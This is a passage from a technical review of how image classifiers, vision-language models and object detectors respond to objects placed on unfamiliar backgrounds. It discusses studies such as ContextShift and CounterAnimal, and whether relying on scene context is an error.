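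In some of the errors, many patches supported the correct label but the network gave another answer. The researchers call these cases "found but lost". The correct label was among the network's top five answers in 98.7% of them, and typically ranked second. In other errors, few or no patches supported the correct label. It was in the top five in only 37% of these cases, and its median rank was ninth.

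Errors of this last kind account for most of the fall in accuracy at larger distances. A foreign scene therefore seems mainly to prevent this network from detecting the object, and less often to make it drop an object it has detected. Re-ranking the network's answers can correct some of the "found but lost" errors.

### Choosing the hardest combination in advance

ImageNet-OOC1k spreads its tests over hundreds of labels, so it cannot easily show which combinations of object and background cause trouble for most classifiers. Li studied this, also in November 2026, using eight kinds of object and eight kinds of background from COCO, with 100 composites for each of the 64 combinations. Li defines a "pairing" as a rule that gives each kind of object a different kind of background, such as sea for trucks and snow for horses. There are 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 40,320 possible pairings.

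Li ranked 40 ImageNet classifiers by accuracy and split them into two groups of 20, using a coin toss to separate every two neighbours in the ranking. Li used the first group only to choose the hardest pairing of objects with backgrounds, the one on which the group's average accuracy was lowest. Li then measured the second group's accuracy on that pairing and compared it with the same group's accuracy on 200 random pairings of the same objects and backgrounds.

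On new photographs, the average accuracy of the 14 measuring classifiers that passed the paste-back check described earlier fell from 50.3% on random pairings to 43.7% on the hardest pairing, a loss of 6.6 points. The loss was below 4.2 points in 5% of the simulated samples of photographs, so this lower bound exceeded the 3-point minimum that Li had set in advance. A third set of photographs gave a loss of 7.1 points.

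The loss is very uneven. The table's third column shows the effect measured with the choosing classifiers on the original photographs, and the fourth shows the measuring classifiers' loss on the new ones. The last column gives the share of COCO's photographs of each object that also contain some of that background.

| Object | Background | Change from plain grey | Loss compared with random backgrounds | Found together in COCO |
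|---|---|---|---|---|
| airplane | building | −51.3 | 22.9 | 37% |
| truck | sea | −21.4 | 13.9 | 2% |
| bus | concrete wall | −16.0 | 6.9 | 19% |
| cat | grass | −23.9 | 6.4 | 5% |
| horse | snow | −10.7 | 2.6 | 3% |
| dog | sky | −0.4 | 1.3 | 18% |
| train | tree | −3.3 | 0.2 | 60% |
| car | clouds | −12.1 | −1.8 | 16% |

The total loss is the average of the eight figures in the fourth column, so airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea account for 70% of it. Li also repeated the search without airplanes, trucks, buildings and sea. The hardest pairing of the remaining labels still lowered accuracy by 3.0 points on the new photographs, but the lower bound was 0.6, too low to meet the criterion.

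Even common combinations of object and background can be hard. Over a third of COCO's airplane photographs include a building. Grass and clouds each appear in 31% of them, but grass backgrounds lowered accuracy on airplanes by 44.1 points compared with grey ones, while clouds lowered it by only 4.2. These shares include photographs where only a few pixels of a terminal are visible on the horizon, whereas in a composite the building fills the whole background. The way a background usually appears with an object may therefore matter more than how often it appears.

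The way Li scores the answers may also contribute. For each of the eight kinds of object, the classifier's probabilities for the matching ImageNet labels are added up, and the largest sum determines the answer. "Dog" has 118 matching labels, but "airplane" has only one. If an unfamiliar scene spreads the probability thinly over many labels, the sum for "dog" can still be the largest, while "airplane" gets only the small probability of its single label. This would favor dogs on any background and make airplanes more likely to be misclassified.

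### Why the original photographs could not show transfer

The loss was slightly larger on the photographs used to choose the pairing. The average accuracy of the 18 measuring classifiers that passed the check fell 7.4 points, from 49.8% to 42.4%. Because these classifiers had played no part in the choice, this result may already seem to prove that the pairing is hard for other classifiers.

Both halves were tested on the same photographs, which is a problem. If 1,000 people each toss a coin ten times, about one will get ten heads, but that person will average only five in the next ten tosses. Likewise, the hardest of 40,320 pairings on one set of photographs is probably hard partly by chance. For instance, a few blurred airplanes may have happened to be placed on confusing buildings. Those pictures would be difficult for the measuring classifiers too.

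Li calculated how much this could matter. The lower bound for the loss on the original photographs is 5.2 points if one treats the pairing as given, but only 1.3, below the required 3, if one allows for the search through all pairings. The new photographs avoid the problem because they had no influence on the choice. They showed that chance had added very little, since the average losses on the two sets differed by less than 0.1 point for the 14 classifiers that passed the check on the new photographs.

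The choice of classifiers did not matter much either. Li divided the 40 classifiers in 200 other ways, and each time the pairing chosen using one half lowered the other half's accuracy on the new photographs, by between 5.8 and 7.6 points. All 200 pairings chosen this way put airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. A simpler search, which needs much less computation because it only picks the hardest of the 200 random pairings, lowered accuracy on the new photographs by 5.3 points, compared with 6.5 for the full search when both include all 20 classifiers. The difference is within the margin of error.

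### Does a hard test change the ranking?

A harder test would be more informative if it showed that some classifiers that seem good depend heavily on easy backgrounds. Li therefore looked for pairs of classifiers that swapped places. One classifier was reliably ahead of the other over all 64 combinations in 79 of 91 pairs on the new photographs and in 127 of 153 pairs on the original ones. Li counted a pair as reversed only if the leader fell behind by more than 2 points on the hardest combination, even at the end of the margin of error most favourable to the leader. No pair met this criterion.

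That standard is demanding, and some classifiers changed places in the raw scores. In five pairs of classifiers, the leader fell behind by more than 2 points, but the margin of error was too wide to count these as reversals. Accuracy on the hardest pairing also had a correlation of 0.93 with ordinary ImageNet accuracy. The hard pairing thus mostly widens the gap between weak and strong classifiers, because the weak ones lose more accuracy.

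### Photographs that nobody edited

All these results depend on pasted objects. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) sorted real photographs instead. They collected pictures of 45 kinds of animal from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife observations, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. For each animal, they kept one background on which a particular CLIP model did well and one on which it did badly. Their dataset, CounterAnimal, has 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

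The CLIP model recognised 97.6% of the polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. For vultures, its accuracy was 87.8% against the sky and 41.8% in trees. Over all the animals, its accuracy fell by 30.2 percentage points from the easy to the hard photographs. For twenty other CLIP models, the drop was between 9.4 and 24.2 points.

These losses have the same weakness as Li's first result. The researchers chose the groups by one model's accuracy on these same photographs, so pictures that are hard for other reasons could be in the hard group and lower every model's score. The model used to choose the groups had the largest loss, as one would expect.

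Real photographs differ in the animal as well as the background, a problem that composites avoid. The bear on the grass is a different bear from the one on the snow, and it may be farther away, partly hidden or in a different pose. To estimate how much this matters, Rubinstein and colleagues used segmentation software to find the animal in both groups of photographs, turned everything else grey and enlarged the animal to fill the picture. If the backgrounds had caused the whole difference between the groups, it should have disappeared.

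For a large CLIP model, the difference shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points. The background explains about 6.5 points of it, or 43%, and the researchers conclude that the hard photographs are simply harder. They found the animal by picking the segment that gave the highest probability for the correct label, which is impossible in practice, but a method that does not use the correct label left a similar difference of 8.8 points. With less precise segmentation software, 12.7 points remained. Some of the remaining difference could come from poor segmentation, if the software segments a brown animal on brown earth less accurately than a dark one on snow.

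After this correction, real photographs and composites give effects of similar size. The 6.5 points are close to Li's 6.6 and to the 6.0 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-9. The match is partly a coincidence, since the tests use different models, labels and baselines, but a typical effect of about this size seems well supported.

Both kinds of test also show that a scene can be hard for models even if the object is often found there, such as a vulture in a tree or an airplane near buildings. In both, what is hard for some models tends to be hard for others.

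The results are less consistent about which models cope best. On CounterAnimal, classifiers trained on ImageNet lost less accuracy than CLIP models. On Bersch and colleagues' composites, the one CLIP model followed the same downward trend as the other 34 models. The difference may partly come from how the CounterAnimal photographs were selected, because Wang and colleagues looked for backgrounds that mislead CLIP. A set chosen with an ImageNet classifier might have put the ImageNet models at a disadvantage instead.

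### Models that answer questions about pictures

Researchers have also begun to test newer vision-language models, which reply in words, on images with changed backgrounds. The available results predate the strongest models of late 2026 and are mixed, since removing a scene can help one model and harm another.

*Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) compares two openly available models, LLaVA and InternVL, on objects in their full scene and on the same objects with the rest of the image masked. Masking the scene raised LLaVA's accuracy from 62% to 71% but lowered InternVL's from 91% to 76%. The gap between them shrank from 29 points to 5, so the models seem to differ more in how they use the surroundings than in how well they recognise an isolated object.

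A full scene usually contains several things, and a model may name the wrong one, so LLaVA's improvement need not mean that the surroundings misled it about the object. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) also found that removing the background helps such models when the object is clearly visible, probably because it removes other objects. Blurring the background worked best overall, since it directs attention to the object but keeps some of the context. With the object masked, the models could still use the background to help identify it.

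*ORIC* (2025) tests models with questions about COCO photographs in which an object does not fit its surroundings, and the leading models of the time still struggled with them. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) provides a more controlled test for CLIP models. Like Li's study, it shows every object on the same set of backgrounds, in this case 33 kinds of object on generated scenes that include snow, desert and rooms.

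In videos, too, the object matters more than the scene. *RO-Bench* (2025) tested models with questions about edited videos. Changing the background lowered accuracy about as much as changing the visual style, but much less than changing the objects.

*Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?* (2025) provides the clearest comparison with people. It uses animated figures that act out an activity without props. The models were much more accurate when the background fitted the activity, and most were much less accurate when it was misleading, though the openly available models were less affected. Whatever the background, people scored almost perfectly on multiple-choice questions and at least 89.5% when they answered in their own words. The movements therefore contained enough information to identify the activity, even when a misleading background caused models to fail.

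## Do object detectors keep finding the same objects?

Detectors mostly keep finding the same objects. When a detector fails one of these tests, it usually misses an object rather than mislabeling it. In the most detailed recent test, pasting objects into new scenes raised the number of missed objects by 24% to 72%, depending on the detector, and by up to 227% for photographs with only one object. The detectors missed few objects to begin with, however, and even in the least fitting scenes, the share of objects for which they produced a usable box fell by less than a quarter.

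### Why detection is harder to test

A classifier gives one answer per photograph, while a detector gives one for every object it finds. Tian and colleagues note that COCO's validation photographs contain 7.3 objects on average. Any of these can be the target, and the others are then part of the background. If a tester paints over all three dogs in a photograph, a change in the first dog's box might come from the loss of that dog or of its neighbour. Tian's group therefore edits around one object at a time, so a photograph with seven detected objects requires seven tests.

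The tester also has to match the boxes in the two outputs, and a box in one may have no match in the other. Unlike a classifier, which always ranks some label first, a detector can miss an object or report one that isn't there. *Uncertainty-aware Metamorphic Testing for Robust Object Detection Models* (Wang, Ishimoto and colleagues) therefore requires that each object still be detected after an edit, with the same label and a box of similar shape and position. *Search-Based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues, 2026) also counts ambiguous cases, in which a detector makes conflicting predictions for the same object.

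Missing an object can be more dangerous than mislabeling it. A self-driving car will probably still brake for a truck it labels as a bus, but it may not brake for a truck it doesn't detect.

### An elephant in the living room

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) gave the best-known early demonstration in *The Elephant in the Room*. They cut an elephant out of one COCO photograph, pasted it into a picture of a living room and moved it around. At some positions, one of the strongest detectors of the time missed the elephant, and at another it labelled the elephant "chair". The detector also missed a cup and a book at several of the elephant's positions and relabelled a chair as a couch, in some cases when the elephant wasn't touching them.

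The experiment combines two tests. The whole living room is a new background for the elephant, and adding the elephant changes the cup's background. The cup's own pixels stay the same unless the elephant covers them.

To measure the second effect, the researchers moved objects across 29 photographs in steps of five pixels and compared the boxes before and after. They paired old and new boxes with the same label so that the total overlap (IoU) was as large as possible. The score for a position is

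total IoU of the pairs / max(*n*′ − 1, *n*),

where *n* is the number of boxes before the paste and *n*′ the number after it. They subtract 1 to allow for the pasted object's own box. Suppose the detector first finds a chair, a cup and a couch. After the paste it finds the chair (IoU 0.95 with the old box), the couch (0.85) and the elephant, but not the cup. The score is 1.8/3, or 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5 this position counts as unaffected, although the cup is gone. With a threshold of 0.7 it counts as affected.

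| Positions included | Affected at 0.5 | At 0.7 | At 0.95 | At 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20.6% | 31.3% | 53.7% | 75.6% |
| No object more than 20% covered | 6.7% | 8.2% | 22.6% | 51.3% |
| No object covered at all | 4.5% | 5.0% | 9.0% | 22.4% |

At the lower thresholds, most of the effect comes from covering objects, which would make them harder for people to see too. The last row is a fairer test of a background change. Its 22.4% includes tiny shifts of the boxes and its 4.5% leaves out many lost objects, so neither figure is the share of positions at which an object disappeared. Changed labels explain only part of the changes in detection. When the researchers let boxes with different labels match, the share in the first row fell from 20.6% to 15.9%.

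The score can also fail to reflect a false detection. If the detector misses the pasted elephant but reports a dog that isn't there, the subtraction cancels the dog's box, and the score can still be 1.

Rosenfeld and colleagues propose several causes, including non-maximum suppression, a clean-up step in many detectors. A detector first produces many overlapping boxes, then keeps the most confident one and discards those that overlap with it too much. If the pasted object partly covers another object and the covered object's box disappears, a box it had suppressed may survive and suppress another in turn, so the effect can spread across the picture.

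The researchers suspect that the main cause is *feature interference*, in which the network mixes information from an object with information from its surroundings. In one picture, a detector labelled a partly hidden cat "zebra". Blacking out everything outside the cat's box didn't change the label. Also blacking out the pixels inside the box that weren't part of the cat corrected the label to "cat", but adding random noise outside the box then changed it to "dog". So pixels both inside and outside the box can influence the label. This is only one picture, though, and black areas and noise can disturb a network for reasons unrelated to the original scene.

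Detectors made similar errors when the researchers copied an object to another place in the same photograph, so strange combinations of objects are not the only trigger. For instance, a detector labelled a copied cow's foot "remote" when it was near a television. But the copies also had cut edges, so the pasting itself could still be a cause.

### Detections with low scores in 2019

Tian and colleagues ran their 38 edits on ten detectors, using COCO and Pascal VOC, an older collection with 20 labels. They took every detection that overlapped an annotated object by an IoU of at least 0.5 and counted those with an object-relevancy score of at most 0.5. The rates ranged from 8.5% to 29.1%:

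| Detector (network that extracts the features) | COCO | VOC |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 27.0% | 28.3% |
| SSD (ResNet-50) | 21.2% | 16.7% |
| SSD (VGG-16) | not tested | 14.4% |
| SSD (MobileNet) | not tested | 21.5% |
| YOLOv3 (Darknet-53) | 15.1% | 8.5% |
| YOLOv3 (MobileNet) | 29.1% | 17.4% |

Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that might contain objects and then labels them, while SSD and YOLO locate and label objects in one pass. The choice of feature network seems to matter at least as much as this difference. On both datasets, YOLOv3's rate was about twice as high with the small MobileNet as with the larger Darknet-53.

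As with the classifiers, half of the score comes from removing the object, so these figures don't measure how often detectors lose objects. Neighbouring objects can also lower a detection's score, because that half of the score ignores labels. For instance, if the tester removes a motorcycle, the rider's box still covers much of the place where the motorcycle was.

The VOC figure for Faster R-CNN is also based on only 918 detections, compared with 10,610 for YOLOv3 with Darknet-53, although the two detectors have similar accuracy (mAP 78.3% and 81.5%). The paper does not explain the difference in the number of detections.

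### Adding one more object

MetaOD, Wang and Su's tool, inserts objects only where they don't overlap those already found, so it avoids covering them. The main experiment used 500 COCO photographs as backgrounds and inserted objects cut out of 1,000 others. MetaOD kept only the largest 10% of these cut-outs. For each background, it chose one that resembled the objects already in the picture and scaled it to their average size.

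Wang and Su tested commercial services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, along with four public models. The detectors made errors on 38,345 of 292,206 images (13.1%), with individual rates from 10.5% to 15.6%. For example, after a vehicle was added to one street scene, a detector no longer found a cyclist and several cars.

The researchers looked through about 800 of the error-causing images and found only recognition failures, in which a detector missed an existing object or reported one that wasn't there. They found no wrong labels or badly placed boxes. The equality rule described earlier partly explains the lack of badly placed boxes, because it tolerates fairly large shifts. But the rule does count a changed label as an error, so changed labels must have been rare.

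The 13.1% overstates the chance that an arbitrary extra object causes an error, because the tool is designed to find errors. It inserts objects close to existing ones, which in a pilot study caused 2,529 errors in 14,850 images (17.0%), compared with 1,454 (9.8%) for random positions. When an insertion causes an error, the tool also moves the object towards the middle of the scene for as long as the error persists. The published counts show that this step added 9,386 images to the total, all of them errors. Without them, the rate is 28,959 of 282,820, or 10.2%.

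A detector that finds more objects in a photograph has more chances to fail, as with photographs that have several labels. The most accurate of the public models found about 15 objects per photograph and failed on 14.0% of the edited images, while IBM's service found fewer than three and failed on 11.4%. IBM's service was therefore probably less stable per object, despite its lower failure rate.

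### ContextShift

*ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) is the most detailed study of current detectors. It tests Faster R-CNN, a recent YOLO model (YOLO26M) and three transformer-based detectors (Deformable DETR, RF-DETR and D-FINE). The source images are the 4,952 COCO validation photographs that contain annotated objects.

The published dataset has 131,885 images. About 24,000 are unedited copies for comparison, and about 64,000 have a plain background of a single colour, a smooth gradient or blurry noise. In the rest, one object is rotated, resized or moved within its own photograph, and an inpainting network fills the gap it leaves. The software creates composites with natural backgrounds during the test, so the dataset does not include them. It takes these backgrounds from Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of place, and uses only those in which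 a detector finds no objects.

The table shows how much the number of missed objects changed. The first test covers all objects in all photographs, the second covers one randomly chosen object per photograph, and the third covers only the 1,079 photographs that contain a single object from one of 30 categories. Each object in the second and third tests appeared on 30 backgrounds.

| Detector | Single colour | New scene, one object chosen | New scene, single-object photographs | Average precision in the third test |
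|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | +43% | +72% | +227% | −11% |
| RF-DETR | +9% | +51% | +184% | −22% |
| YOLO26M | −3% | +24% | +159% | −7% |
| D-FINE | +11% | +57% | +152% | −13% |
| Deformable DETR | +6% | +27% | +90% | −19% |

New scenes therefore seem to do more harm than a single colour. Blurry noise was the worst of the plain backgrounds, with an average increase of 32%, compared with 20% for gradients and 13% for single colours.

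Faster R-CNN was affected most in all three tests. Missingness bias might be part of the reason, but convolutional networks in general did not do badly on plain colours. YOLO26M is also convolutional and missed slightly fewer objects than before. Deformable DETR missed only 6% more, although it uses the same kind of feature network as Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50).

Moving an object within its own photograph raised misses by an average of 16%. (The paper's summary table has a minus sign here, but the results for the five detectors average +16.4%.) Rotating and shrinking objects did much more harm, but these edits change the object, so the losses are not evidence about backgrounds.

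### Are there fewer boxes because objects are lost?

In the single-object test, the detectors returned 31% to 44% fewer boxes than on the original photographs, and false alarms fell by 33% to 61%. Zlotnikov and colleagues call this pattern *prediction suppression*, in which a detector in an unfamiliar scene omits objects instead of confusing them with others.

False alarms should fall in this test anyway. The edit removes the shadows, reflections and unlabelled objects that can cause them in an ordinary COCO photograph, and the new scenes contain nothing that a detector recognises. Each false alarm that disappears also lowers the number of boxes.

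This effect was large in one variant of the study, where the researchers chose scenes by how often an object and its setting occur together in COCO's captions. YOLO26M missed 15% fewer objects than on the originals but returned 38% fewer boxes. D-FINE and Deformable DETR also missed fewer objects and returned 37% and 32% fewer boxes. A fall in the number of boxes is therefore poor evidence that detectors are losing objects, which the count of missed objects measures directly.

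But that count depends heavily on the choice of scenes. The main figures give equal weight to equal intervals on the researchers' scale of how well a scene fits the object, so rare, extreme combinations count as much as common ones. As a control, the researchers sorted scenes by how similarly two short descriptions were worded, one with the setting and one without, which amounts to choosing scenes at random. Misses then rose by 40% to 126%, about half as much as in the main figures. That range is a better guide to how much an arbitrary new scene increases misses of an easily found object.

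### How average precision hides the losses

Faster R-CNN missed more than three times as many objects in the single-object test, yet its average precision fell by only 11%. Most of this difference arises because the detector missed few objects before the edit, so a small drop in the share it found was a large increase in misses. Suppose a detector finds 95 of 100 objects before the edit and 84 after it, with no false alarms. Average precision is then the share of objects found, so it falls from 0.95 to 0.84, or by 12%, while the number of missed objects rises from 5 to 16, or by 220%. Someone who relies on the detector to notice pedestrians will care more about the increase in missed objects.

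Average precision can even rise while objects disappear. Suppose some photographs contain ten dogs in total:

| | Correct boxes | False alarms | Dogs missed | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original background | 9 | 2, both ranked first | 1 | 0.74 |
| New background | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0.80 |

On the original background, the two false alarms are the most confident boxes, so precision starts at zero and peaks at 9/11 at the end of the list. The average precision is 9/10 × 9/11, or 0.74. On the new background, the false alarms disappear and all eight remaining boxes are correct, so the average precision rises to 8/10 × 1, or 0.80, even though the detector misses two dogs instead of one.

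Something similar may have happened to YOLO26M on new scenes. In the single-object test, its misses rose by 159%, but its false alarms fell by 48% and its average precision fell less than any other detector's. Testers checking whether a detector keeps finding the same objects should therefore report missed objects and false alarms separately, along with the number of objects missed before the edit.

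### Does the box disappear or only lose confidence?

A box may be missing because the detector's confidence in it is below the cut-off (0.25 in the main tests), or because the detector produces no suitable box at all. In the first case, a lower cut-off would restore the box.

Zlotnikov and colleagues checked this by counting *candidates*, which are boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5 with the object and a confidence of at least 0.01. They sorted the composites into five equal groups by how well the scene fitted the object, and measured two changes from the original photographs:

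| How well the scene fits | Objects with a candidate | Average confidence of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Worst fifth | −22.5% | −3.3% |
| Second | −7.3% | +0.3% |
| Middle | −3.6% | +0.8% |
| Fourth | −5.9% | +0.7% |
| Best fifth | −9.9% | −0.6% |

The number of objects with a candidate fell much more than the confidence of the remaining candidates. Lowering the confidence cut-off to nearly zero recovered only some of the lost objects. The researchers conclude that a foreign scene mainly prevents candidates from forming.

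There is good evidence that a lower cut-off will not bring most of the lost objects back. The explanation is less certain, because the study counts a box as a candidate only if its confidence is at least 0.01. Suppose a detector gives ten objects a confidence of 0.90 each, and after the edit eight of them get 0.87 and two get 0.005. By the study's definitions, 20% of the candidates have disappeared and average confidence has fallen by 3%, which is close to the first row of the table. The average leaves out the two lost objects because it covers only objects that have a candidate both before and after the edit. But the detector still drew a box around each of them, with much lower confidence.

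The contrast between candidates and confidence appeared mostly with natural scenes. With a single-colour background, candidates fell by 2.8% and confidence by 3.0%. With blurry noise, candidates fell by 8.4% and confidence by 6.3%.

### Why the best-fitting scenes are not the easiest

The table also shows that the detectors did best when the scene fitted the object neither well nor badly. Zlotnikov and colleagues measure the fit, or compatibility, by how often an object and a kind of scene occur together. They ran a detector over about 1.8 million Places365 photographs and computed the *normalised pointwise mutual information* of each pair:

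NPMI = log₂[P(*o*, *s*) / (P(*o*) × P(*s*))] / −log₂ P(*o*, *s*)

P(*o*) is the share of photographs that contain the object, P(*s*) the share that show the scene, and P(*o*, *s*) the share with both. If an object is in 1/8 of the photographs and a scene is in 1/16, they would occur together by chance in 1/128. If they actually occur together in 1/128, the NPMI is log₂(1)/7, or 0. If they occur together four times as often, in 1/32, it is log₂(4)/5, or 0.4. The scale runs from −1 (never together) to 1 (always together). The NPMI of pizza is 0.87 with pizzerias, about 0 with pubs and −0.18 with Zen gardens.

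The researchers suggest that an unsuitable scene gives a detector too few clues, while an object pasted into a suitable scene often doesn't look the way it normally would there. For example, a car pasted onto a street may be the wrong size, face the wrong way or hover above the road.

Another explanation is that an object's usual surroundings can hide it. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, the seal study mentioned earlier, placed 44 seals in each of 15 environments. Of the 42 lost detections, 29 were on beaches, rocks or winter backgrounds, where seals live, while offices, cities and deserts caused almost none. The researchers note that sand, rocks and snow sometimes obscured the seals' features. On some other backgrounds, the detector mistook parts of clouds or studio equipment for seals.

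The extremes of the scale may also contain different objects from the middle. People appear almost everywhere, so their NPMI is probably close to zero for most scenes, while sinks and boats are much more strongly associated with particular places. If detectors find people more easily, performance will peak in the middle even if the background has no effect. Comparing scenes separately for each kind of object would test this.

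The peak also depends on the definition of compatibility, as the trend did for classifiers. When the researchers measured compatibility by how often an object and a setting occur together in captions, average precision rose steeply and then leveled off, with no clear decline among the most common combinations.

### Unedited photographs

To check that pasting was not the cause, Zlotnikov and colleagues repeated the analysis on the original COCO photographs. A scene classifier labelled each photograph, and the researchers again divided the resulting 36,335 object-scene pairs into five groups by NPMI. Detectors did best in the middle group. Compared with that group, they missed 29% to 66% more objects where the scene fitted worst and 8% to 23% more where it fitted best. Varying the blending of the composites, from a raw paste to heavy smoothing, changed the size of the losses but not the overall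 pattern.

Editing alone therefore does not explain the losses. But as with the polar bears on snow and on grass, the objects in unedited photographs differ along with the scenes. For example, a car in a kitchen photograph is probably outside the window, where it is small and partly hidden.

### Detectors that search for what the user describes

Open-vocabulary detectors have no fixed list of labels and instead mark whatever matches a word or description the user types. In *Consistency Beyond Contrast*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested two of these detectors, GLIP-T and FIBER-B, on D³, a benchmark of 10,578 photographs with detailed descriptions. They made three new versions of each photograph by pasting its objects onto generated landscapes, skies and seasonal scenes.

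Average precision fell from 19.1 to 16.8 for GLIP-T and from 22.7 to 20.1 for FIBER-B. These figures understate the effect, because a quarter of the new test set consists of the original photographs. If average precision were a simple mean over images, it would be about 16.0 and 19.2 on the edited images alone, a drop of roughly 3 points, or 15%, for each detector. The study reports only average precision, so it is unclear whether the detectors lost objects, moved their boxes or marked the wrong things.

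Some of the loss may be legitimate, because a description that mentions the surroundings, such as "a person in a kitchen", may no longer apply after the edit. Scores fell by 2.5 and 2.8 points for descriptions of something present, but by only 1.1 and 1.3 for descriptions of something absent.

*Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) reports a result similar to the one with the elephant. The researchers used a generative model to add objects at random places on photographed roads, then prompted Grounding DINO, another open-vocabulary detector, to find an "object on the street". Whether it found an object depended more on where the object was than on what it was. Even when every added object was a robot, the misses clustered in certain parts of the road, while the detector found robots elsewhere in the same scene.

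## When is a changed answer a fault?

The background of a photograph can help identify the object in it. Computer mice are common on desks and rare beside washbasins, and a classifier that uses this fact will make fewer mistakes on ordinary photographs than one that ignores it. The object-preserving relation still counts every changed answer as a violation, because it is based on the assumption that the background should not matter.

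### The case for using the background

Suppose a photograph is so blurred that a white oval in it could be a computer mouse or a bar of soap. In such photographs, two thirds of mice look more like a mouse than like soap, but so does one third of soap bars. Suppose also that 95% of these ovals are mice on desks, while 98% are soap beside washbasins. If the blur is the same in both places, Bayes' rule combines the two kinds of evidence by multiplying odds (the vertical bar means "given"):

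odds of mouse to soap = P(look | mouse) / P(look | soap) × P(mouse | scene) / P(soap | scene)

For an oval that looks more like a mouse, the first ratio is 2. On a desk, the second ratio is 95/5, or 19, so the odds are 38 to 1 and the probability of a mouse is 97%. Beside a washbasin, the second ratio is 2/98, so the probability of a mouse is 4%. The best answer changes from "mouse" to "soap" although the oval is the same, and a metamorphic test would report a violation.

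A classifier that uses only the oval's appearance is wrong a third of the time. One that also uses the scene always answers "mouse" on desks and "soap" beside washbasins, because the scene is stronger evidence here than the oval's appearance. It is wrong for 5% of the desk pictures and 2% of the washbasin pictures, or 3.5% overall if the two scenes are equally common.

Real classifiers gain much less from the background. Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016), in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, trained one copy of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on cropped objects and another on pictures with the objects blacked out. The background network alone correctly classified 14.4% of ImageNet's validation images. Adding its scores to those of the object network raised accuracy from 60.8% to 61.8%. When the networks relied on software to locate the object, accuracy rose from 40.7% to 41.8%.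 Part of these gains may come from combining two networks, which often helps a little whatever they have learned.

On unedited pictures, the background also helps more often than it harms. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, a network seemed to need the background to classify roughly 35% of pictures correctly, while the background misled it on few.

### Do people use the background too?

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether a fitting scene helps people see an object or only helps them guess. In a 1982 experiment by Biederman and colleagues, people read the name of an object, saw a scene for 150 milliseconds and reported whether the object had been there. They did better when the object fitted the scene, but they also more often reported fitting objects that were absent, such as a sofa in a living room without one. Hollingworth and Henderson showed in 1998 that the original analysis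 had averaged these false alarms over all scenes, and that the advantage disappeared when they counted them separately. Markov and Võ (2025), in *Scene consistency enhances state representations of real-world objects*, note that later researchers struggled to replicate the early results.

Davenport's *Context in Object and Scene Perception* (2005) describes experiments, first published with Mary Potter in 2004, that were designed to leave less room for guessing. Twelve people saw 28 colour photographs, each with an object pasted into the foreground. Each photograph appeared for 80 milliseconds, followed by a scrambled image, and participants then typed the object's name without a list of options. They named 82% of the objects in fitting scenes, such as a priest in a church, and 68% in unfitting ones, such as a priest on a football field. In 168 trials with unfitting scenes, participants named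 the object that would have fitted the scene only once, and the scoring corrected for such guesses.

Munneke, Brentari and Peelen (2013), in *The influence of scene context on object recognition*, repeated the experiment in Italian with the same pictures. People named 77.4% of the objects in fitting scenes and 56.0% in unfitting ones. The researchers suspected that matching colours might explain the difference, since the priest's robes resembled the church wall. So they made 56 new greyscale pictures and swapped objects of similar shape, such as a streetlight and a living-room lamp. People still named more of the objects in fitting scenes (63.0%) than in unfitting ones (49.7%), so the kind of scene seems to matter as well as its colours.

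These results show that people name objects more accurately in fitting scenes than in unfitting ones, but not that a fitting scene is better than no scene. When Davenport showed the objects alone on white, people named 91% of them, perhaps because the outlines were clearer. Similarly, *The role of contextual materials in object recognition* reports that people named objects more accurately in fitting scenes than in unfitting ones, but no more accurately than on scrambled textures.

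Surroundings help more when the object is hard to make out. In *When Pigs Fly* (2021), normal surroundings improved recognition compared with no surroundings, especially for small objects. People did slightly worse than with no surroundings when a small object floated in the air, and much worse when it was also in the wrong kind of place. The object still matters most. In *Putting visual object recognition in context* (2019), even blurred surroundings helped people, but for the two larger of three object sizes, blurring the object lowered accuracy more than blurring everything else.

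People may also rely on backgrounds less than networks do. Zhu and colleagues merged the ImageNet labels into 127 broader ones and gave volunteers 256 images:

| What the picture shows | People | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Object only | 81.3% | 75.3% |
| Background only | 18.4% | 41.7% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the volunteers because AlexNet, unlike them, had trained on hundreds of thousands of pictures without objects. Still, people's use of context does not justify every way a network uses it.

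### The case against it

Using the scene helps only while objects stay in their usual places. If someone pastes the blurred ovals so that mice and soap are equally common in both scenes, the classifier that uses the scene is wrong half the time, while the one that ignores it is still wrong only a third of the time. Xiao and colleagues found a similar trade-off in real networks. A network trained on pictures with random backgrounds was 17.3 points more accurate on such pictures than one trained on the originals, but less accurate on unedited photographs.

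How much a classifier should rely on the background therefore depends on where people will use it. Software that sorts holiday photographs will mostly process pictures of objects in their usual places, but a self-driving car also has to recognise objects in unusual places, such as a sofa on the motorway.

A more general reply is that a clear view of the object should be enough to identify it. Suppose the photograph is sharp, and its pixels are 10,000 times as likely if the object is a mouse as if it is soap. If the washbasin alone puts the odds of a mouse at 2 to 98, the combined odds are 10,000 × 2/98, or about 204 to 1 in favor of a mouse. A classifier that weighed the evidence correctly would still answer "mouse", so a change to "soap" would be a mistake even if context counts as evidence.

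Both sides can therefore agree about many cases. A changed answer is a fault if the object is clear enough to identify without the scene, and may be reasonable if it is not. The violations among small objects in the 2021 study are hard to judge because a ball that covers a few dozen pixels may be ambiguous.

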